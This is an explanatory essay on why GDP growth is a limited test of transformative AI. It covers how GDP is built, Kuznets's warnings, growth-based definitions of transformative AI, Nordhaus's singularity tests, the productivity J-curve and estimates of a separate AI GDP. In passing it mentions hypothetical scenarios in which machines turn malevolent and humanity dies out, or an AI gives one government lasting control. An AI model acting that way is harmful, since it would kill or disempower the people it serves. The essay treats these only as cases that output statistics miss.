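# Limits of GDP as a measure of the value and risk of transformative AI

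## What GDP counts and what transformative AI means

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Economists divide it by population to get GDP per person, and treat growth in that figure as a rough guide to how fast living standards are rising. Many now judge the importance of artificial intelligence (AI) by how much it speeds up growth in GDP per person. Others think this test misses much of what people hope for and fear from AI.

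*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025) plots US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024, with four possible continuations to 2050 that cover most of those hopes and fears. From 1870 to 2024, GDP per person grew by about 1.9 percent a year, doubling roughly every 37 years and increasing about eighteenfold in total. Two world wars and the Great Depression did not change that pace for long. Neither did electrification, the internal combustion engine or the computer, although people at the time thought these technologies were at least as important as AI seems today.

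In the simplest of the four futures, AI is one more technology of this kind and the 1.9 percent trend continues. Wynne and Derr thought it more reasonable to expect a modest boost, in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. They took that number from the low end of a range by Goldman Sachs economists, which runs up to 3.0 points with a median of 1.5. Ten years of growth at 2.2 percent instead of 1.9 would leave income about 3 percent above trend, or a few thousand dollars per person in 2050, which they called "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

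The other two lines depict a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy rapidly and unpredictably. In the benign scenario, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and the line rises steeply. In the other, machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and the line drops to zero. Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme, though they noted that scientists were concerned enough about extinction to call for guidelines on AI development.

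The two extreme lines drew most of the attention. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, correctly complained that neither comes from a model or a regression. Wynne and Derr themselves labelled both lines hypothetical, so neither is a forecast. The lines are more useful for showing what GDP per person leaves out. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, joked that the result of modelling extinction is easy to guess: "GDP goes to zero". The chart shows the end of humanity as a loss of income per person and does not count the deaths. If half the population died and each survivor went on producing as much as before, the line would not move. (Strictly, an extinct country has no GDP per person, since zero divided by zero is undefined.) The extinction line also need not differ from the others until the year of the disaster.

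If machines make nearly everything at almost no cost, prices collapse. Economists disagree about whether GDP, which adds up goods and services by their prices, would then soar. Understanding why they disagree requires some knowledge of how statisticians calculate GDP.

### How statisticians build the number

*Measuring the Economy* (McCulla and Smith, 2015), a primer from the agency that compiles the US national accounts, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, uses a loaf of bread to explain how GDP is counted. A farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $3, and the baker sells bread to a consumer for $7. Adding up all three sales gives $11, but this counts the wheat three times and the flour twice. Statisticians therefore count only the bread, because its price already includes the wheat and flour. These are intermediate goods, which firms buy and use up in production.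 Adding what each producer contributed beyond its purchases ($1, $2 and $4) also gives $7, as does adding the income earned at each stage.

For a whole country the sum of final spending is

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

where C is consumption by households, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. Imports come off because C, I and G include purchases of foreign goods, which somebody else produced. Investment here means new equipment, buildings, software and the like, along with additions to stocks of unsold goods. It does not mean buying shares. A good that a firm uses in production for more than a year counts as final, so a new data centre enters GDP as investment, while the fee that a business pays to run its queries there is an intermediate cost. Imported chips inside the data centre add to I and come off again through M. Because GDP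 is a "gross" measure, statisticians subtract nothing for wear: equipment that is obsolete in three years counts for as much as equipment of the same price that lasts for twenty.

Suppose the households in an economy buy only contract reviews from a law firm. In year one, the firm sells 10 reviews at $300 each, so GDP is $3,000. In year two, the firm pays an AI company $200 for a service that does much of the reading. The firm cuts its price to $150 and sells 20 reviews. Households again spend $3,000. The $200 is an intermediate purchase and isn't added to that total, so GDP is still $3,000, of which the AI company added $200 and the law firm $2,800. If the AI company is in another country, the $200 is an import and GDP falls to $2,800. If the clients were businesses, the reviews would be intermediate goods too, counted in GDP only through the price of what those businesses sell.

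With the AI company at home, then, nominal GDP (GDP at the prices of the day) has not grown, although people have twice as many reviews. Real GDP removes the change in prices so as to track quantities. Statisticians get it by dividing spending by a deflator, a price index that starts here at 1.00 and falls to 0.50 when the price of a review halves:

real GDP in year two = $3,000 ÷ 0.50 = $6,000 in year-one dollars

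Real GDP has doubled. If the population grew from 100 to 120 over the same period, real GDP per person rose by two thirds, from $30 to $50.

All of that growth comes from the deflator. If statisticians had decided that a review done largely by software was a different and inferior product, and recorded no fall in price, they would have reported no growth. If they had decided that the new reviews were better because they caught more errors, they would have made a quality adjustment and reported more than a doubling. A quality adjustment treats a better product at the same price as a fall in price. With thousands of products, statisticians must also choose how much weight to give each price. The American accounts use a chained index, which updates the weights each period. The choice of weights matters a great deal when some prices collapse and others do not.

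McCulla and Smith list the care of one's own children, volunteer work and illegal activities among the things GDP omits, because statisticians lack data good enough to value them. Where the data exist but a market price does not, statisticians estimate a value. They value many government services at what they cost to provide, and treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves. GDP also excludes capital gains, because a rise in the price of an asset is not income from production, so a rise in an AI company's share price adds nothing to GDP by itself. A household that uses a free chatbot to review a contract has bought nothing that would count as consumption, and many critics of GDP focus on this gap. McCulla and Smith also state that GDP is not a measure of well-being, since it does not account for poverty, crime or literacy.

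### Kuznets and the purpose of national income

That disclaimer is as old as the official statistics. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) traces those statistics to 1932, when Senator Robert La Follette used a Senate resolution to direct the Department of Commerce to report on the national income. La Follette believed that federal spending could help end the Great Depression, but deciding where to spend required better data than the government had. Simon Kuznets, an economist at the private National Bureau of Economic Research, ran the study, and the department delivered it in January 1934.

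Kuznets (1934), in *National Income, 1929-1932*, a summary of the study, put the net product of the economy at $83.0 billion in 1929 and $39.4 billion in 1932, a fall of 53 percent. Prices had also dropped steeply, but the deflator was uncertain from the start because Kuznets had no price index that covered the whole economy. With the poor substitutes available, he could say only that the real decline was between 30 and 40 percent.

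*GDP*, an essay by Policy Research in Macroeconomics on the statistic's origins, quotes at length a warning from Kuznets's longer report to the Senate. Kuznets complained that people read their own ideas of welfare into an income figure, whatever the estimator had assumed. They infer from a 30 percent fall in national income that welfare has fallen by 30 percent, or suppose that a country with twice the income of another is twice "as well off". Kuznets wrote that such statements hold only under "a host of 'ifs'". The figure omitted unpaid work within the family, which Kuznets regarded as part of family life rather than the nation's business life. It also did not reflect how income was distributed or how unpleasant it was to earn. Kuznets concluded that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from its national income.

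Critics of GDP often quote these lines, but Kuznets did not oppose measuring national income or connecting it with welfare. According to *Measures and Motivations* (Kane, 2012), a history of the early estimates, Kuznets saw the figure as an important but imperfect measure of economic welfare and wanted to improve it. He thought the total should in principle include some household services, once someone found a reliable way to estimate them, and that an ideal measure would recognise that people spend part of their income on "regrettable necessities" instead of things they want.

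In the 1940s, Milton Gilbert and colleagues at the Department of Commerce built estimates of gross national product, which resembles GDP but counts the output of a country's residents wherever they produce it. Wartime planners needed to see how military purchases competed with households and firms for the country's productive capacity, so Gilbert counted all government purchases as final product, whether or not they benefited anyone. Kuznets objected that under this method public spending would always raise measured growth, whether or not people were better off. Gilbert's treatment prevailed, and GDP, which replaced gross national product as the headline American figure in 1991, still includes government purchases.

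GDP grew out of tools for managing a depression and supplying a war, and it suits those jobs well. Jorgenson (2017) argued in *Production and Welfare* that its originators meant it to measure production, and that people misuse it as a stand-in for welfare because the national accounts contain no measure of welfare. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that anyone who rejects GDP as the test of AI will need a replacement.

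### Transformative AI

Economists use GDP to measure the effects of AI, as they would for any technology. In one influential part of the AI debate, growth is part of the definition of transformative AI, which is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, introduced a definition of this kind in 2016, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, based a widely read forecast on it in 2020.

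In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra explained that the term "transformative AI" was meant to refer to whatever could make AI progress "really intensely good or intensely bad". The term concerns only the size of the impact, so it leaves open whether the AI would be a single program or something spread across the economy like the industrial revolution, and whether it would have feelings.

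Impact is hard to measure, though. One could argue that ordinary software already meets the standard, since the growth of the past eighty years would not have been possible without it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra wanted a more precise definition and chose AI systems capable of causing a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

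The factor of ten comes from historical growth in gross world product (GWP), which is GDP summed over all countries. GWP grew by roughly 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and by about 1 percent after 1850. Cotra took growth today to be 2 to 3 percent, so AI of comparable importance would have to raise it to 20 or 30 percent. At 20 percent a year, the world economy would double in less than four years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent. Cotra called this a very extreme standard and noted that most economists consider even 6 percent implausible in this century.

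Wynne and Derr's preferred scenario in the Dallas chart raises growth in American income per person from 1.9 to 2.2 percent, and the top of the Goldman Sachs range would raise it to 4.9 percent. Cotra's threshold for transformative AI is far higher. It applies to world output rather than income per American, but adjusting for that difference would not close the gap. Transformative AI in this sense corresponds to the chart's line that shoots upward, an outcome Wynne and Derr saw little reason to expect.

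Defining transformative AI by GDP growth makes the concept more precise, but it counts only impact that shows up as output, whereas the definition was supposed to depend only on the size of the impact, whatever its kind. If an AI system gave one government lasting control over all the others, or killed everyone within months of its arrival, that would matter at least as much as the industrial revolution, even if annual growth never reached 20 percent.

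Cotra's wording partly avoids this objection because it refers to the growth the software *would* cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable. A system could therefore qualify while the published statistics stayed flat, for instance because its owners kept it to themselves or a catastrophe came first. But then nobody can use those statistics to check whether a system meets the definition, and the hypothetical growth is still measured in GDP, which depends on choices about prices and quality.

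Wynne and Derr used the economic framing, in which AI is judged mainly by output, productivity and living standards. The main criterion in the geopolitical framing is AI's effect on power and security between states.

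## The view that economic growth is the right test of AI

In the February 2025 podcast episode *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, what the company would do with so much machine intelligence if its AI revenue grew tenfold. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was GDP growth. He argued that since people compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, the economy should grow as if it were going through one. He dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work) as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

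Nadella was imprecise about the numbers, also mentioning 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for rich countries. He seemed to think that rich countries' current growth of 2 percent vanishes after inflation, but the usual figure is already adjusted for inflation. If his 10 percent is also a real figure, the world economy would double about every seven years, which is still well short of Cotra's 20 to 30 percent. World output grew by no more than about 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, so the Industrial Revolution would have failed Nadella's test by a wide margin. He also had a commercial reason to distrust announcements of AGI, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI at the time limited its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI.

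Still, the 10 percent test rests on a good principle, which is to look for AI's effects outside the AI industry. Nadella expected the businesses that use AI to be the big winners, and warned that companies can go badly wrong if they build computing capacity without checking that customers get real value from it.

### The case for GDP

GDP counts each product in proportion to what people pay for it, which helps show how much a technical advance matters to the whole economy. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Yet American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970, because production also needs labour, energy and materials, which did not get cheaper nearly as fast.

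The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* applies the same check to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Kurzweil's argument implied that real US economic growth would be at least 3.5 percent a year from about 2002. From then to 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic.

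AI benchmarks can mislead in the same way as computing costs. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that models quickly reached top scores on standardised tests such as the bar exam, and that a strong score does not necessarily mean a model can do the job. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark, but they cannot tune one to GDP, because statisticians assemble it from surveys, tax records and company accounts across the whole economy and check total spending against total income.

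GDP growth can overstate the benefits of AI during a boom, because building a data centre adds to GDP as investment whether or not anyone later finds a use for it. Economists who use growth as a test therefore usually look at productivity as well, meaning output per hour worked or output per unit of labour and capital combined (total factor productivity).

GDP also has a long history, so economists can use it to compare AI with electricity or the computer, as Wynne and Derr did. And it gives a common unit to people who disagree about nearly everything. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, defines a slow AI takeoff by how long world output takes to double. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points. The highest, from a model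 by the research group Epoch AI, is 30 points, though the model's lead author does not personally expect growth that fast within ten years. The estimates do not all measure quite the same thing, but that cannot explain why the highest is more than 400 times the lowest.

### How closely GDP follows welfare

None of this would help much if GDP per person had little to do with how well people live. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, checked this by building a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality. They imagined someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing which person. By what factor λ would one have to multiply everyone's consumption in the United States to make that prospect exactly as attractive as living as a random person in France? That factor is French welfare relative to American welfare. In the simplified version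 of their formula,

log λ = u × (e − e′)/e′ + (log c − log c′) + (v − v′) − ½(σ² − σ′²)

where e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ² is the variance of log consumption, a measure of inequality. The marks denote American values, and u is the value of a year of life in the other country.

Across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, this measure had a correlation of 0.98 with income per person, but the two typically differed by about 35 percent. French income was 67 percent of the American level, but French welfare was 92 percent because the French lived longer, worked less and shared consumption more equally. South Africa had 16 percent of American income and 7 percent of American welfare, and early death was a major reason its welfare was lower.

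The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the sample runs from Malawi, with about 1 percent of American income, to the United States, and almost any sensible measure of well-being would correlate with income over a range that wide. The deviations from the correlation matter more for AI. In the scenario that Wynne and Derr preferred, AI leaves American income about 3 percent above trend after ten years, and a modest change in working hours, life expectancy or inequality could easily outweigh that. GDP is a much safer guide to an AI boom that multiplies income several times, at least if the gains reach most people and nothing terrible happens to them.

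### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Growth of 10 or 20 percent would be obvious once it arrived. Nordhaus wanted to know whether other statistics could reveal that it was on the way, and started from a simple model in which labour and information capital (computers, software and the like) produce all output:

growth of output = θ × (growth of capital's quality + growth of its quantity) + (1 − θ) × growth of labour

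Here θ is capital's share of income, and growth depends on how it changes as computing gets cheaper. If firms can easily substitute information capital for people (an elasticity of substitution above one), they spend a growing share of their money on it and θ rises towards 1. Output then depends on capital alone. Since the economy produces its own capital, more output means more capital, better technology makes each unit of it more productive, and the growth rate rises without limit. If substitution is difficult (an elasticity below one), θ shrinks towards zero and growth falls back to the growth rate of the labour force, however good the computers become.

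Nordhaus derived five signs of an approaching singularity from this model, added a check for mismeasurement, and applied all six tests to American data up to about 2015. Productivity growth averaged only 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, though it should have been rising if a singularity were near. The ratio of capital to output was slowly falling, when it should have been rising at an accelerating rate. If official statistics were missing big improvements in information technology, the industries that use it should have shown unexplained productivity gains, but such gains were not widespread. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution were too close to one to be conclusive.

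Two tests were weakly positive. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information capital's share of the total capital stock. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. At the recent pace of about half a percentage point a year, that share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

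That was a fair description of the data, but the projected date is much less reliable. Nordhaus called the projection primitive, and a straight line is a strange way to extrapolate a process that accelerates if the theory is right. In the simulation itself, growth becomes extremely fast only after about 70 years, so an economy on that path would fail the productivity test for a long time before passing it by a wide margin.

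The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, also called the Takeoff Tracker, builds on Nordhaus's tests with 12 indicators, updated monthly. It keeps three of his tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. The researchers dropped the elasticity of substitution and the mismeasurement test because regular, reliable estimates are hard to get. They also dropped the capital-output ratio. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but they think it might well fall in a takeoff, as each machine produces more.

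| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; real interest rates; total energy use; capital's share all the way down the supply chain, both for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest |
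| Contradictory | None |

The supply-chain indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up with the owners of capital. A share of 100 percent would mean that no stage of production used human labour, including making the machines. Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can charge higher rates.

To grade an indicator, the researchers fit a trend to past data, typically from 1997 to 2019, then simulate where the indicator would be if the trend had stopped in 2010. An actual value higher than 80 percent of the simulated values counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95 percent counts as strong evidence. An old trend can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing, as happened with both strong indicators, which were climbing long before ChatGPT. All the direct measures of growth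 were neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff", and nothing in the table suggests they were too cautious.

### The American economy in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reaches a similar view in a different way. It came out in November, but most of the analysis was completed in June. Investment in data centres has risen sharply, and 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, puts the planned total above $1 trillion. Demand for memory chips and other inputs has pushed up prices enough to raise headline inflation. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on employment look small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers.

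AI investment has added surprisingly little to American GDP because so much of the equipment is imported. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the investment alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brought the total to 0.6 percent and took 0.3 percentage points off unemployment. These estimates cover the effects of spending on AI and optimism about it. They exclude any productivity gains from AI, and Furman thought signs of those were visible only "if you squint".

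American productivity growth has picked up. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, output per hour grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. If AI were responsible for the extra 1.1 points a year, its effect would already exceed most of the forecasts in Cunningham's table. But Carollo and colleagues judged that the pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. Soto and colleagues found faster productivity growth in industries more exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but these industries' trends had not changed much over time. Growth of 10 percent would need little interpretation, but growth is a limited test of AI when the increase is only about a point, because an increase that small could have many causes.

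### Does AI matter little, or do its effects lag?

Some economists take the small effects at face value. In Cunningham's summary, Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks in the American economy and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Automating them would save about 27 percent of their labour costs, and labour is only part of total cost, so he forecasts a gain in total factor productivity of no more than 0.71 percent over the decade.

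The multiplication is correct, but its inputs are uncertain. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, and the savings come from experiments with early AI tools. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on research. Carollo and colleagues already see AI speeding up research and development, and cite examples from mathematics, protein science and AI research itself. Acemoglu's number is a reasonable estimate of how the AI available in 2023 would affect the tasks people did then.

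The other explanation is that AI's effect on growth is delayed. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They add that economies have always been slow to absorb such technologies. The Goldman Sachs economists in Cunningham's survey found that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, once roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) also describes a minimal effect on the aggregate figures as expected while adoption was low.

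Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why measured productivity might even fall at first. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. The firm moves 10 of them to reorganising its work around AI, which means cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and training colleagues. Output drops to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If statisticians valued the new procedures at cost, they would record $1 million of investment and no fall. Two years later everyone is back at ordinary work and output reaches $12 million. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, which overstates the improvement because the official figures never counted the investment that made it possible. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

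The mechanism is plausible and fits what Soto and colleagues report about AI: clear gains in experiments on single tasks, shallow use in most firms and little gain in economy-wide totals. But unrecorded investment lowers measured output only by the amount invested, so to hide eight extra points of growth in a single year, firms would have to divert an additional 8 percent of everything they produce into reorganisation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would have raised the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. That gap built up over decades, at less than a percentage point a year. The J-curve could explain why a moderate AI boom is missing from the statistics, but growth anywhere near Nadella's 10 percent would still appear in them.

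Brynjolfsson has bet that the delay will end soon. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports his $400 wager with Robert Gordon, an economist known for doubting that new inventions will match the great ones of the past. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year over the 2020s. The result will show who forecast growth better, but Brynjolfsson could win because of a pickup that had little to do with AI. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a more specific sign, a widening productivity gap between the industries most exposed to AI and the rest. If firms come to use AI heavily and that gap still has not widened after several years, delay will be a much less convincing explanation.

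## The view that GDP misses much of what AI produces

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, describe several ways besides unrecorded investment that the statistics can miss what AI does. They expect official figures to show an AI transformation only after a long lag, because statisticians will first have to update their surveys, their categories and some of their concepts.

Not all of these gaps make GDP too low. GDP leaves out the value people get from using AI for free, but it already includes most of the AI that firms buy, under headings that don't identify it as AI.

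### What the accounts leave out and what they hide

GDP counts a household's chatbot subscription as consumption but leaves out its use of a free version. OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users, so roughly 96 percent of users added nothing to consumption. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which studied card payments by 174 million people, found that about 2.9 percent of American consumers were paying for a major generative AI service in April 2026. Nearly all of them had plans costing $30 a month or less.

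Free use of AI can even lower GDP. If a household used to pay a law firm $150 to review a contract and now asks a free chatbot, GDP falls by $150 unless the household spends the money on something else. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of chatbots that sort patients by urgency, which could do the job as well as a clinic while recorded output fell. The economists Hulten and Nakamura call this "output-saving technical change".

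When a firm buys AI as an intermediate good, the price of its products already reflects that AI, but nobody can see how much of GDP came from AI. Coyle and Poquiz complain that statistical agencies do not record which AI services firms buy, and that existing surveys group them with other software. Surveys of adoption typically record whether a firm uses AI but not how much it spends on it. AI built into a product such as Microsoft 365 is even harder to separate.

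Changes in how firms organise work are also hard to see. Coyle and Poquiz compare them with the arrival of steam power. If statisticians at the time had kept tables of what each industry bought and sold, the tables would have shown more steam engines and cotton, but not the factory system. To see that, someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers. Today an airline may use AI to plan routes that burn less fuel, and a newspaper may replace junior reporters with software and a few editors who check its drafts. The savings show up in total factor productivity, but that is the growth left over after economists account for labour and capital, so it reveals little about the cause. Coyle and Poquiz therefore want regular surveys of the tasks people do at work and how long they spend on them.

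Better data on business purchases and work processes would help settle whether AI caused the recent pickup in American productivity, but would not necessarily show a larger pickup.

Quality change is more serious, because it can make real GDP too low. Statisticians are best at adjusting for quality when a product has features they can list and compare, as a car does. An AI service can improve from month to month at the same price, in ways that are hard to list. Coyle and Poquiz found virtually no work on this in official statistics. The problem is worst where statisticians value a service at what it costs to provide, as they do for much of government. If AI lets a welfare office decide the same number of claims with half the staff, the office's measured output may fall along with its wage bill. Statisticians also treat long-lasting creative works, such as songs and films, as investments and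 value them at their cost or market price, but an AI-generated song costs almost nothing to make and may have no obvious market price.

### Why imported chips cancel out

AI also crosses borders in ways that are hard to track in national accounts. A British firm might pay an American company to run a model on servers in Ireland, using chips made in Asia. Coyle and Poquiz think attributing the investment and capacity to the right country will require much more detailed trade statistics.

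The treatment of the chips themselves is straightforward. Suppose an American company builds a data centre for $100 million and spends $70 million of that on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so

change in GDP = change in I − change in M = $100 million − $70 million = $30 million

The $30 million is the part that people in the United States produced, such as the building and its wiring. The equipment counts towards GDP in the countries that made it.

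This explains how a large investment boom can add so little to growth. According to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects AI-related spending on hardware and intellectual property to pass an annual rate of $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4 percent of the American economy. Yet Goldman expects this spending to add only 0.6 percentage points directly to GDP growth in 2027, or 0.2 points excluding investment in semiconductors. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips in the third quarter of 2026. After a data revision that raised both, their contributions to growth were about equal in size and opposite in sign.

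Subtracting imports is correct for measuring American production, so this is a poor example of GDP missing something. An error arises only when statisticians record one side of the transaction and miss the other. If $20 million of the chips in the example appeared in imports but not in investment, GDP would rise by $10 million instead of $30 million. Goldman says that official figures on business investment do undercount semiconductors, which is probably why its estimate is so much higher when it includes them.

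### New accounting rules

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for calculating GDP. Its 2025 edition now lists AI as a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset. If a firm pays its staff $1 million to build a dataset for its own long-term use, that will therefore count as an investment of about $1 million, just as developing software would.

According to Coyle and Poquiz, the new edition recommends valuing data at its production cost plus an allowance for profit. They accept that this is the most practical method for now, but point out that the value of training data depends on how good the resulting models are. As models improve, an old dataset can become worth far more than it cost to produce. Neither change puts a value on a free chatbot.

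British GDP still follows the 2008 edition, which covers software and research but does not mention AI. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) plans to fill some of the gap with a thematic account, a type of satellite account that presents statistics on one theme alongside the main national accounts. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, identifies the categories of products the account will draw on. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to define AI, where to find the data, and how to decide which country an AI asset belongs to. The account will follow the principles of the core national accounts, so it should show much more about business use of AI than about the value of free use.

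### An economy on an island

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates a separate GDP for AI. If every American AI data centre and research laboratory stood on one island, the island would import electricity, chips and human labour, and export answers to people's queries. AI GDP is the value of what the island produces minus the value of what it imports. Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey, of the Bank of Canada, present it as a complement to ordinary GDP.

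They began with projections of how much electricity AI data centres use, because computation rises in proportion to power for a given mix of chips. They used data on the chips in use to convert electricity into hours of work by each type of chip, then multiplied those hours by the chip's lowest contract rental rate. This gave spending on AI computation of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computation roughly tripled each year. A separate estimate from chip sales produced broadly similar results, after adjusting for its global coverage.

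They divided the computation equally between training (including other research) and inference, the running of finished models to answer queries. They counted training as an investment, since it produces models that remain useful for some time. For inference, they assumed that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times what the computation costs. They then subtracted electricity and labour. The chips cancel out, as they do in the American accounts, because they count as both investment and imports for the island.

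| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Labour | −1.9 | −4.7 | −11.3 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The AI economy was worth about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. It was growing at roughly 145 percent a year before adjustment for prices.

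The adjustment makes a huge difference. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token (a word or fragment of a word) fell by about 97 percent a year. But models were also giving longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94 percent. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Combining this with the growth in spending gives

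growth in real inference output = 2.4 × 16 ≈ 39-fold a year

For training, they used an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year. They combined everything in a chained index and found that real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in each of 2024 and 2025, making it roughly 744 times as large in 2025 as in 2023.

For comparison, the American consumer price index for computers fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, or roughly 10 percent a year, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Korinek and McKelvey say statistical agencies consider even a fall of 20 to 30 percent a year exceptional.

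The nominal estimate depends on several rough assumptions. The equal division between training and inference is based on anecdotal evidence. The calculation holds each chip's rental price constant, although actual prices vary. The authors know little about AI companies' profit margins, and the real figures depend on those margins having stayed fairly stable. Changing these assumptions could change the $250 billion estimate considerably but would have much less effect on the 2,600 percent figure, which comes mostly from the price index for inference. If the price of an answer had fallen by only 80 percent a year, real inference output would still have grown about twelvefold.

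The effect on American GDP is much harder to determine. Suppose statisticians decided that the $200 AI service in the law firm example was 16 times as good as last year's. The AI company's real output would rise sixteenfold, but so would the law firm's real purchases, and the two changes would cancel. Real GDP would rise only if statisticians also decided that clients were getting better or cheaper contract reviews.

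Korinek and McKelvey calculated an upper bound by assuming that all the improvement in AI services passed directly into the final products that people buy. On that assumption, the official figures missed 2 percentage points of American growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Such a small sector can add this much because its measured growth is so fast. A sector that makes up 0.1 percent of the economy adds about 1.5 points to growth if its real output rises sixteenfold. At the upper bound, better statistics would be enough to show part of the boom that Nadella was looking for. But a law firm with a model 16 times as good does not produce reviews that are 16 times as good, so the true figure is probably far below the upper bound.

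The estimates still have practical uses. Because they start from electricity, they include free use of AI, which revenue figures leave out. A government that wanted to tax computation would need to know how much there is, and one that relies on income taxes would want early warning if AI began to replace workers. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), a shorter policy brief, Korinek and McKelvey urged statistical agencies to start building AI satellite accounts now. It took decades for research and development to be counted as investment, and agencies may not have that long to adapt to AI.

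### Asking people what AI is worth to them

Another approach is to measure what AI is worth to the people who use it. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) develops a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP (the B stands for benefits). It relies on consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid minus what they paid. When a good is free, researchers can ask its users how much money they would accept to give it up.

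In the 2023 manuscript of *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated Facebook's contribution to welfare through an experiment with a representative sample of American internet users. Participants' choices had real consequences, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Counting Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth from 2004 to 2017. Counting improvements in smartphones added about 0.63 points, but that estimate relies on valuations of phone cameras from a Dutch university laboratory, which are weak evidence about a whole country.

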